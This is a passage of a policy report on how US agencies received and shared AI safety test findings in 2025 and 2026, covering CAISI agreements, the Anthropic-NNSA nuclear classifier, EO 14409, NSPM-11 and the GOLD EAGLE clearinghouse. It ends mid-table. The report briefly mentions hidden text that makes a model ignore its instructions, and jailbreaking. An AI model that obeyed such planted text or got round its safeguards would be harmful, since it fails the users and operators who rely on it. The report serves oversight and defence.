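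The plan only lists "recommended policy actions", so it is weaker than a presidential memorandum that gives agencies orders and deadlines. But NIST treats CAISI's share of the actions as assignments, and counts seventeen in *Careers at CAISI*. The table shows the assignments most relevant to sensitive findings, plus two actions that other agencies would lead. It follows the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy from an online archive of AI policies.

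| Task | Who leads | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | Developers, and agencies with expertise in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons |
| Test adversaries' AI systems for weaknesses and backdoors | CAISI | National security agencies |
| Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects | Nobody named | Intelligence agencies, Energy, CAISI, National Security Council, OSTP |
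| Hold meetings at least twice a year on how to test models | CAISI | Federal agencies and researchers |
| Set up a centre to share AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | CAISI, National Cyber Director's office |
| Encourage the responsible sharing of information on AI vulnerabilities | Defense, Homeland Security, Director of National Intelligence | OSTP, National Security Council, White House budget office, National Cyber Director's office |

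The first task covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which Lutnick had left out of his examples. It does not name the agencies that would help. The NNSA has relevant expertise on nuclear weapons, and NIH has it on viruses, but the wording gives neither a right to take part. CAISI leads the work, so it would presumably choose which agencies help.

The third task could help CAISI's testers. If intelligence agencies told them that a foreign laboratory was training a model to find flaws in industrial software, they could test American models for the same ability. But the task concerns intelligence about foreign projects, and the plan does not provide for sharing CAISI's findings about American models in the same way.

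The plan is most specific about cybersecurity. The centre led by Homeland Security would be modelled on existing groups in which companies warn each other about attacks, so a water company could hear about an attack on an electricity company's AI system. Federal agencies would share information about known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate", preferably through the channels they already use for ordinary software flaws. The plan also recommends that CISA's instructions for handling cyber incidents require agencies' security chiefs to consult other officials, such as those at CAISI, so CAISI might learn of problems that no developer had reported.

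Most of this concerns weaknesses in AI systems rather than dangerous abilities. If a hidden line of text can make a model ignore its instructions, a bank that uses the model needs to know, and the plan gives several agencies a part in telling it. A model's skill at breaking into banks is not a weakness of this kind, and every bank needs to be warned about it, whether or not it uses the model. Homeland Security could perhaps have treated such a finding as "AI-security threat information" and shared it through the new centre, but the plan does not define this phrase.

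### The May 2026 agreements

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow CAISI to test the companies' models before and after release and to do related research. NIST said it had also renegotiated its previously announced partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan.

Journalists disagreed about which partnerships NIST meant. MeriTalk thought NIST meant the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, while Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that the new agreements built on earlier ones with the same three companies. MeriTalk is probably right, because the institute had announced agreements only with Anthropic and OpenAI. But some testing may have started without an announcement. In slides from 27 March 2026, NIST seems to have counted three memoranda of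 understanding with frontier companies, one more than the public knew about.

NIST did not list the terms that changed, but the biggest difference between its two announcements concerns other agencies. In August 2024 NIST mentioned only the British institute as a partner in the work. In May 2026 it provided for testers from across the US government and for tests in classified settings. A company that signed in 2026 therefore knew that people outside the Commerce Department might test its model.

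According to the March slides, companies waived their terms of service under the memoranda so that CAISI could "jailbreak and probe for security issues". Jailbreaking a model means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, which developers normally forbid their customers to do. The waiver matters less if the developer has already removed the safeguards, as NIST said developers frequently do. But testers also need to attack the version the public will use, to see how well its safeguards work. NIST did not say whether the waiver also covers an NSA specialist who joins such a test.

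CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, far more than the two early tests Biden had asked for, so it and its partners must have had a lot of practice at working together. It isn't clear from the total how many of the tests involved another agency or produced a result that worried anyone.

Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute at the same time. The company expected the work to help with "national security and large-scale public safety risks", according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. A finding about a Microsoft model could therefore come from either the US or the UK.

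### What the announcement leaves out

NIST did not explain what happens to a result after the test. It described the feedback that other agencies' experts give CAISI, but not what CAISI would send to them or to agencies that had not taken part. Still, CAISI evidently meant to share at least some of what it learned. NIST said the agreements would help ensure "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities", which would be hard to achieve if CAISI shared nothing, and the March slides listed distributing findings to national security agencies among the goals of TRAINS.

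NIST's announcement does not specify who decides whether a finding can be shared with another agency, or on what terms. Suppose a chemist from the Energy Department joins a test and watches a model correct a mistake in a recipe for nerve gas. Nobody has to send her the finding, because she has seen it, and she might want to warn Homeland Security the same afternoon. As far as the announcement shows, the agreement with the developer could require her to ask CAISI first, limit the use of results to improving the model, or leave her free to warn anyone with a lawful government purpose.

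It also does not mention whether CAISI would tell the developer which agencies had received its results, or how quickly CAISI would have to act on an alarming result. NIST said it drafted the agreements to be flexible so they could keep up with advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible when nobody knows what the next model will do, but it could also leave CAISI and the company to settle these matters during an emergency.

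The type of agreement may affect how well the law protects what a company provides. In its March slides, NIST listed its agreements with frontier companies as memoranda of understanding. It listed cooperative research and development agreements, and another type it called DTAs, only for organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics. If the May agreements are also memoranda, the developers probably do not get the five-year protection for results of cooperative research, and must rely on the general rules for company secrets and any promises they negotiated.

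Two White House offices may also have gained a more direct view of CAISI's findings that spring. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that Lutnick invited OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI around April 2026, citing an unnamed Commerce official who spoke to the technology news site The Information. NIST was still describing the centre in late September as a unit that reported directly to NIST's director. If Kratsios and Cairncross accepted, they could ask to see a finding as managers, without CAISI having to decide whether to share it with another agency.

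### A nuclear filter that keeps the secrets secret

Nuclear findings seem to have largely bypassed CAISI. NIST's March slides list cyber, chemical and biological capabilities as the subjects of CAISI's national security tests, but not nuclear ones. Anthropic worked on those directly with the NNSA, and its account of their work in 2025 does not mention CAISI.

Anthropic wanted to notice when someone was using Claude to work on a nuclear weapon, but some of the knowledge needed to recognize such a person's questions is secret. The NNSA had that knowledge but could not share it with Anthropic. The NNSA also could not read users' conversations to find the concerning ones, because Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy.

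They got around this by building a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories in much the same way as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic described how they did it:

1. NNSA staff used what they had learned from a year of red-teaming Claude to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon, and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them give it to Anthropic's team.
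2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic took some example questions from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the NNSA the scores.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the questions correctly. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic could use this without having the knowledge behind it. Its staff could learn that a certain kind of question was worrying, but not why a weapons designer would need to ask it. The NNSA never had to see a real user's conversation.

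A list of worrying questions can reveal what matters in building a bomb, so the NNSA presumably left out any indicators that would give too much away. If so, the classifier would be worst at spotting the most expert questions. An engineer in a foreign weapons programme might know to ask them, but a terrorist group starting from nothing probably would not.

In tests with the generated questions, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which Anthropic announced as 96%. This is a good result, but the test was quite small and unlike real life. Given these three figures, nearly three-quarters of the questions must have been worrying ones. FedScoop reported that there were more than 300 questions, so perhaps only 80 or so were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in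 50 would still have about a one in five chance of wrongly flagging none of 80.

Small error rates matter a lot because almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose 100 out of a million such conversations are dangerous. A classifier with that error rate would flag about 95 of the dangerous ones and roughly 20,000 harmless ones, and someone would have to separate the two.

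Anthropic found some false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had prompted discussion of nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic thought the classifier worked well in practice but did not give an accuracy figure for real conversations.

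Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, so that other developers could make similar filters with the NNSA. Anthropic's competitors could then benefit from the NNSA's classified testing even if no other agency read the results. A competitor would probably still need the NNSA's permission to use the list and its help to check the filter.

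Anthropic's account does not cover what happens after the classifier catches a real user trying to build a weapon. The FBI would be very interested in the user, and the NNSA would be interested in his questions. Anthropic could report him voluntarily, but it did not describe an agreement with either agency about when it would.

### Where biological findings go

Biology has no equivalent of the NNSA, so CAISI is the most obvious place for a developer to take a worrying result about biology. Usually the developer does not have to tell anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that Congress has not passed a law giving the government broad powers to regulate AI or its use in biology, and that some companies have written their own rules.

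In early 2025, Anthropic voluntarily gave AISI some biological findings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it kept from the public. If NIH or the CDC needed to know about a result that a company had sent only to AISI, AISI would have had to tell them.

Official instructions from 2025 did little to ensure that it would. Lutnick did not include a health agency among CAISI's partners, and the Action Plan's sections on biosecurity and on testing for national security risks don't name one either. Other parts of the plan do give health agencies work. NIH would help plan a programme to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land, and the Food and Drug Administration would help companies try out new AI tools.

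A health agency could still take part under the plan's general wording. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security read the task of testing frontier models as including agencies with "relevant expertise in biological risks", which would surely cover NIH. The plan's biosecurity section supports this less clearly. It calls for CAISI to build and update its tests with national security agencies and "relevant research institutions". NIH is a research institution, though few people would call it a national security agency.

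NIH belonged to TRAINS, and CAISI's chemistry and biology team says it works with specialists in government and industry. NIH may therefore have seen a good deal of the developers' findings, but it had no written right to any of them. The CDC was in a weaker position than NIH.

Which agency should receive a finding also depends on the kind of model. The Center for Health Security notes that large language models pose different biological risks from models built for biology. A language model might help an amateur through laboratory work that he would otherwise get wrong, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies could look for people trying this. A biological model might help a skilled scientist design a virus that existing vaccines do not stop. The health agencies would then need the details early to work out which vaccines and treatments were at risk. CAISI's team works on both kinds of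 model, but the companies in the 2026 agreements are best known for general-purpose models.

Anthropic thought that its work with the NNSA could be a model for other areas of national security. In biology, a list of warning signs would be easier to share because less of the knowledge is classified. But the filter would have to handle far more innocent questions, since students, doctors and researchers routinely ask about viruses. Someone would also need to check the filter's labels, and several agencies could claim that role.

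The Action Plan's main proposals on biosecurity concern companies that make DNA to order, because someone who gets a dangerous design from an AI model will often need to buy the DNA for it. The plan would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and would have OSTP help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. Suppliers would also want to know if CAISI found that a model could disguise a dangerous sequence well enough to get past their screening. The plan proposed a centre to pass on roughly this kind of warning about cyber threats, but its biosecurity section has no equivalent, so CAISI would have to decide for itself whether to warn DNA suppliers and how much to tell them.

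## June 2026: two presidential orders give the NSA the leading part

In June 2026, President Trump signed two orders that gave the security agencies, especially the NSA, much more say over how the government tests AI models. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, he directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for early access. The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. On 5 June he signed NSPM-11, which cancelled Biden's memorandum and gave the NSA's AI Security Center the central role in new partnerships with AI companies. CAISI still had its agreements with developers, but neither order gave it a task.

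The orders followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model that can carry out cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work. This helps explain why the Treasury, which had done little on AI policy before, got such a large role in EO 14409, and why the order's testing provisions deal only with cyber.

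### A secret threshold

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (EO 14409, 2026) gave the three agencies until 1 August to develop a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, such as breaking into a series of test networks. A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model".

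The reporting duty under Biden had depended mainly on how much computing power a developer used, which the developer could work out for itself. A threshold based on what a model can do is a better guide to the danger, but the test is classified, so a developer can't reliably tell whether its model meets the threshold without asking the government.

The NSA Director makes the decision. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, and may bring in others from the Department of War. The secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, must be consulted only on the design of the benchmark and the access scheme. CAISI could therefore have tested a model for months and still have no formal chance to warn the NSA Director against misjudging it.

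The order is slightly unclear about what the NSA Director decides. Trump told the agencies to "determine the threshold" and gave "such a determination" to the Director. Read strictly, that means he sets the threshold but doesn't judge whether each model meets it. But someone has to make that judgement, and the Federation of American Scientists, among others, reads the order as giving him both jobs.

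The agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Trump did not mention sharing them with other parts of the government. The agencies that run the process will presumably see the results, but the Energy Department, whose laboratories study attacks on the power grid, would see them only if someone chose to share them.

### Thirty days of access

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks on 1 October so that they can fix their systems before criminals get anything similar. The developer could first ask the government whether the model is covered and, if it is, let the government use it from 1 September. The 30 days end when these "trusted partners" get the model, not at the public release, which might come weeks later. The developer and the government would choose the partners together.

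All of this is voluntary, and Trump specified that section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service said there could be gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built their models and what their own red-teamers found. The government might therefore receive a company's test results as well as its model, although section 3 mentions only access to the model.

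The order makes access subject to six kinds of "appropriate" requirements, each of which could restrain something different. It does not define them, so their effect depends on how the agencies and developers wrote them into the finished framework, which is not public.

A confidentiality requirement would keep a company's information from the public and its competitors. It might do little to stop one agency from sharing the information with another, because the Justice Department has generally read such language as aimed at disclosure outside the government. A developer that wants to keep its information within the NSA should say so explicitly.

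A nondisclosure requirement could limit onward distribution more directly, especially if each person who uses the model has to sign it. A CISA analyst who promised not to discuss the model with anyone outside the test might be unable to warn a water company that the model can take over its pumps. The effect would depend heavily on whether the promise covered what she learned from the model or only the model itself, and whether it had an exception for emergencies.

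Cybersecurity requirements would control where the government keeps the model and what protections it uses. For instance, they might require an isolated computer system, which would exclude agencies without one. They would have less effect on a short written summary of the results, which an agency could send without the model.

Insider-risk requirements guard against people who abuse their authorized access to the model. The government could vet testers, record what they do, or require two people to be present when anyone copies a file. Stricter measures reduce the number of people it can admit. For example, a specialist at a national laboratory whose help would be useful for one afternoon might not be vetted in time.

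Intellectual property protections could stop an agency from copying the model or training another one on its answers. They could also keep a laboratory from using one company's secrets in work with a competitor. The companies would probably care about these protections even if the test found nothing dangerous.

The requirement on use may be the most important for the NSA, given its two jobs. A developer could let the agency test how well a model attacks computers but forbid it to use the model in a real attack. The requirement could also restrict civilian agencies. If it allowed only cyber testing, the Energy Department could not ask the model about nuclear weapons during the 30 days, even though the model was already on a government computer.

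These requirements apply only to access after the NSA has found that a model is covered. A developer may have to show the government a good deal before then so that the NSA can decide. The older laws on company secrets would still apply at that stage, and the framework may add its own protections. But Trump stated that his order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer would want these promises in a signed agreement.

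### Everything that is not cyber

A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at explaining how to grow a dangerous virus would not be a covered frontier model, so section 3 would give the government no early access to it. Biological, chemical and nuclear findings still had to go through other channels, mainly CAISI's agreements with developers and the NNSA's direct work with Anthropic.

Leaving biology out of the new scheme was a choice, since Biden's memorandum had dealt with cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological tests together. The Energy Department has no task in EO 14409. Horizon reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects biology to have a "Mythos moment" soon, though many others doubt it. If he is right, officials could extend the scheme to biology, but they would have to rethink who runs it, because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA have hardly anyone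 between them who could judge a model's advice on viruses.

In mid-2025, according to Horizon, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, mentioned the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as places that could evaluate AI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither of the June 2026 orders publicly settled who would do this.

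### One agency sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. For example, if the benchmark relied on an outdated kind of attack, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the same people who chose the tasks would check the result.

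The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because a lower threshold would cover more models and so give the government, including the NSA, early access to more of them. The officials he must consult can object, but the order gives them no veto.

There is still a good case for the arrangement. Horizon describes the NSA's technical cyber staff as among the deepest in government, and the agency can compare a model's abilities with what foreign hackers do. Developers could train for a published test more easily, and publishing it could show attackers which methods worry the government most. Having one person decide also saves time, which matters when the access period is only 30 days. If the NSA misjudges a model, the developer can still release it because the scheme is voluntary.

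These are strong reasons for the NSA to build the test but weaker reasons for nobody else to check it, since an outsider with the right clearance could check it without publishing anything. Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that do research for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

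The proposal would make the assessors more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could still catch technical mistakes, but they might hesitate to tell an important customer that it had set the threshold to suit itself. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order does not explain what qualifies a company to receive a covered model early.

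OpenAI and others would go further and have a civilian agency do the evaluations, according to Horizon. This would separate testing from spying, but CAISI would need the NSA's help with classified attack methods and probably a much larger budget.

### GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse would find and confirm software flaws, prevent duplicate searches, and help get fixes to those who need them.

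The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, under the name GOLD EAGLE, and said it had already begun to receive and rank flaws. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that it is separate from the scheme for early access to models. A developer could report flaws its model has found without giving the government early access to the model, or give access without reporting flaws.

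Anyone who has used AI to find a flaw can report it to Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a platform, built with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, for reports from third parties. Anthropic agreed to join the clearinghouse and also promised officials advance access to its reports on cyber threats, according to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*. The government will also use models such as Mythos to look for flaws itself.

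The platform is the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which CISA already sponsored for reporting ordinary flaws. A report seems to pass through several hands:

1. GOLD EAGLE's software checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it.
2. If the report meets CISA's requirements, it opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.
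3. Analysts at the CERT Coordination Center, a group within the Carnegie Mellon institute, work with the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
4. They develop a fix and publish the flaw. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which was written for ordinary flaws, has CISA, the software's maker and the person who reported it all disclose at the same time.

Officials have also described VINCE as the place where reports first arrive, so it is not entirely clear how the two systems divide the work. The division matters because whoever handles the reports first sees flaws that nobody has fixed.

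*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the eventual recipients as software makers, the people who run the affected systems, federal agencies and critical infrastructure companies. They should not all get the same information at the same time. A company that makes software for water pumps needs the full details of a flaw to fix it. A town that uses the software mostly needs the fix and, until that exists, perhaps advice to disconnect the pumps from the internet. When the clearinghouse launched, officials were still building a system to distribute information about flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

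It is much less clear what the NSA receives. Under the order, the Treasury consults the NSA, and the White House named the Department of War as a participant. But neither text specifies whether the NSA can see a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it, or whether it may use the flaw against a foreign network in the meantime. It would be good to settle both questions in a published rule, since a company may hesitate to report a flaw if it fears the government will leave it unfixed.

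The choice of the Treasury was controversial. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quoted Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, as saying that the Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships for this work. Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws. But large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, so the Treasury was in contact with some of the people finding the flaws.

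CISA may not have been an easy alternative. Horizon reported that the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

Moussouris also worried that the coordination centre had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. VINCE would hold details of many unfixed flaws in one place, which makes it an attractive target. In November 2026, a cyber incident affected systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). GOLD EAGLE's intake platform is at Carnegie Mellon, not FinCEN, so the incident is weak evidence about the platform's security, but it won't have reassured companies deciding whether to report their flaws.

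They also have legal worries. A bank that reports a security flaw in its systems might be telling its regulator that it broke the rules. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from lawsuits and regulators when they share information about cyber threats, and protects confidentiality. But the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A senior White House official told reporters at the launch that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley suggested that contracts could provide some protection if the act lapsed.

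The clearinghouse collects software flaws, but a developer might want to report more than that. If a company discovers that its model can break into almost any bank, it can send GOLD EAGLE the flaws the model used. It would have to find another way to warn officials that such a model exists and that criminals may soon have one too.

### NSPM-11 and the end of Biden's memorandum

In NSPM-11, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* justifies this by saying that the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerns the sharing of test results, but the rescission also ended the rules on sharing them, including the requirement that agencies send their safety test results to AISI (by then renamed CAISI)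 within 30 days.

The public text of NSPM-11 does not replace that duty. It is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly, and its provisions on information serve that purpose.

The most relevant one required the departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director to form partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026, working through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partners would protect American models from theft, including theft by distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. They could share threat intelligence, run joint red-teaming exercises, vet staff and make data centres more secure.

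A developer could easily reveal a sensitive finding in such a partnership. If NSA specialists join a company's red team to test whether spies could steal its model, they may also learn how the model could help an attacker. NSPM-11 requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", but it doesn't require the NSA to tell CAISI what it has learned. A developer that wants both to know about a finding may have to report it to each separately.

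Trump also ordered the security agencies to set up "joint AI data and model exchanges" by the same date, with help from the Energy Department. The exchanges would work across several enclaves, which are separately protected parts of a network, so that an intelligence agency could use a model that the Department of War had adapted. They are for applications that the agencies have in common and might never carry a test result, but they could make it easier to move a model to the people who ought to test it. Biden had treated getting models to testers as a problem for the Energy Department to solve.

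NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for instance by keeping the ability to switch off a model that soldiers depend on. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include testing and sharing intelligence on threats. An agency could therefore keep getting warnings from a company whose products it had stopped buying.

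Unlike Biden, Trump did not address his memorandum to the secretaries of commerce and health. The text also gives Commerce no assignment, so an NSA official could leave CAISI out without disobeying it. The secretaries' absence from the address list doesn't forbid anyone to share a finding with them, though, and CAISI might well fall within the memorandum's definition of the "national security enterprise", which includes agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role".

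The table compares the recipients in section 3.3 of Biden's memorandum with those in the public texts of the June orders. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, due by 3 September, that may contain further instructions.

| Information | Under NSM-25, until June 2026 | Under EO 14409 and NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that a company volunteers before release | AISI as the primary contact, with separate testing by the NSA and Energy | "The Federal Government", if the model is covered for its cyber capabilities |
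| Government cyber tests | AISI within 30 days, as far as classification allowed | Developers and researchers "as appropriate"; no other agency named |
| Government nuclear tests | The President, through the national security adviser, and AISI as far as classification allowed | Nobody named |
| AISI's first tests, including biological and chemical ones | The developer and the national security adviser, and other agencies "as appropriate" | Nobody named |
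| Warning that a model could seriously harm public safety | The developer, mainly through AISI | No single channel |
| Software flaws found with AI | Not covered in section 3.3 | The clearinghouse, then software makers and the operators of affected systems |
| What agencies learn from joint security work with companies | Not covered in section 3.3 | The agencies in the partnership, through the NSA's AI Security Center |
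| Methods of testing | The President, in yearly reports from AISI and Energy | The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who review methods from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence |

As for the entry on government nuclear tests, the NNSA can still brief the White House on those findings, as it could before 2024. But Biden's memorandum required a report every year, even if nobody asked for one.

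### What TRAINS now rests on

AISI created the TRAINS Taskforce to carry out Biden's memorandum, so the taskforce lost its clearest basis when the memorandum ended. Trump did not mention the taskforce in either order. If its members wrote working rules under the memorandum, those might count as "associated guidance" and have ended too. No such rules are public, so an outsider can't tell whether this happened.

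TRAINS does not need a presidential order to exist, since agencies can generally meet and help each other with their work. It could still rely on Secretary Lutnick's 2025 instructions and the AI Action Plan, both of which had CAISI work with other agencies. The laboratories' part is probably the most secure, because the agreement between Energy and Commerce does not depend on Biden's memorandum. NIH's part is less secure because it appears to have no published agreement.

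TRAINS could no longer rely on a duty to share results. Before June, if the NSA was slow to send a cyber result, CAISI could point to a presidential order with a 30-day limit, but afterwards it had to ask. The NSA might well agree, and Horizon reports that the AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. But such cooperation depends on whether the people involved get along and whether their superiors approve.

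A member can also leave more easily. If the NSA concluded that its own classified benchmark made the TRAINS taskforce unnecessary, it could send a junior person to the meetings or nobody at all. CAISI would then lose its best source of classified cyber expertise, even though TRAINS would still exist.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

About a week after Trump signed EO 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. The Journal's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, also said the White House had told CAISI to remove its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The story appears in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

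The same people said CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies. Some took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Companies including OpenAI had told the administration that CAISI was important and should keep its powers. A White House spokeswoman did not address the halt in the comments the Journal printed, but said the whole administration was working closely together.

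There are reasonable grounds for a pause. An assessment that ranks models by how well they hack could help a criminal choose one. CAISI might also have published a score just as the NSA was deciding to classify that kind of result. It would make sense to agree on what is secret before publishing more.

But a public report is also useful inside the government, because it reaches every agency without anyone having to decide who needs it. A virologist at NIH, a bank examiner at the Treasury and a state official in charge of water supplies can all read it the day it appears, without a clearance or a place on a distribution list. The report would leave out the most dangerous details, but it might tell them enough to ask CAISI for more. Without it, they depend on someone at CAISI or the NSA thinking to tell them about the findings.

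## August to December 2026: a testing framework the public cannot read

The White House did not publish the framework that sets the rules for its new early-access scheme. On 3 August 2026 an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. President Trump's June order, EO 14409, had left some important questions to the framework, such as what a government tester may tell another agency about a company's model. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued for the text in September, and in October the government refused to release any of it.

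### Who receives the models

The government has not published a list of the agencies that receive models or results under the framework. Online lists that cite no named official or document deserve little trust.

The NSA is the agency most likely to see the test results, because the June order has its director decide which models are covered, and he can hardly do that without them. CISA and the Treasury helped set up the classified tests but may not see every result. CISA may also struggle to use the results it receives, since the White House has proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

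In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

The deputy director's wish for "all" models goes well beyond the June order, which offers the government early access only to models that are very good at cyberattacks, and only if their developers agree. The NSA has a practical reason to want more, because it can't be sure that a model falls below its threshold without testing it, and it would learn more about a dangerous model by comparing it with ordinary ones.

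The lawsuit provides firmer evidence about the National Cyber Director's office. The government told Protect Democracy that it had drawn the names of trusted partners, the companies allowed to use a model early, from confidential customer lists submitted to that office for national security purposes. So at least one White House office receives commercial information as part of this process. The government did not say whether the office also receives test results.

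### Which companies have used it

Some large companies knew the framework's contents before the public knew it was finished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, White House staff went over the final version in meetings with industry, including Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Only companies taking part in the process would get the details, according to three unnamed sources cited in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

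OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that has handed over a model rather than only reading the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and called the process "productive". He also said that working closely with the safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere would become more important. This might mean that CAISI helped to test Astra, but he could also have been speaking generally.

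OpenAI is probably not the only developer involved, because the government's list of messages in the lawsuit includes 28 to AI "labs", in the plural, about trusted partners for a covered model. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so some predate the finished framework. They may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the government allowed only a limited group of trusted partners to use in June.

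Outsiders cannot count the participants, because neither the companies nor the government has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. The companies that do disclose a review are also unlikely to be typical, since a developer is probably more willing to mention one if its model passed without trouble than if the model alarmed the NSA.

### What Protect Democracy asked for

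On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested records from the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office (OSTP), the Treasury, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It sued all four on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would require the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over all non-exempt records by 30 September.

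The two sides reached an agreement instead. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws
- documents that identify the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

The government answered on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article by the small news site Bot Mutiny, which worked from the government's letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and noted that it came despite the September agreement. That agreement may only have settled what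 the agencies would search for, in which case the refusal did not break it.

The government had to describe each record without revealing what was in it:

| Record | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
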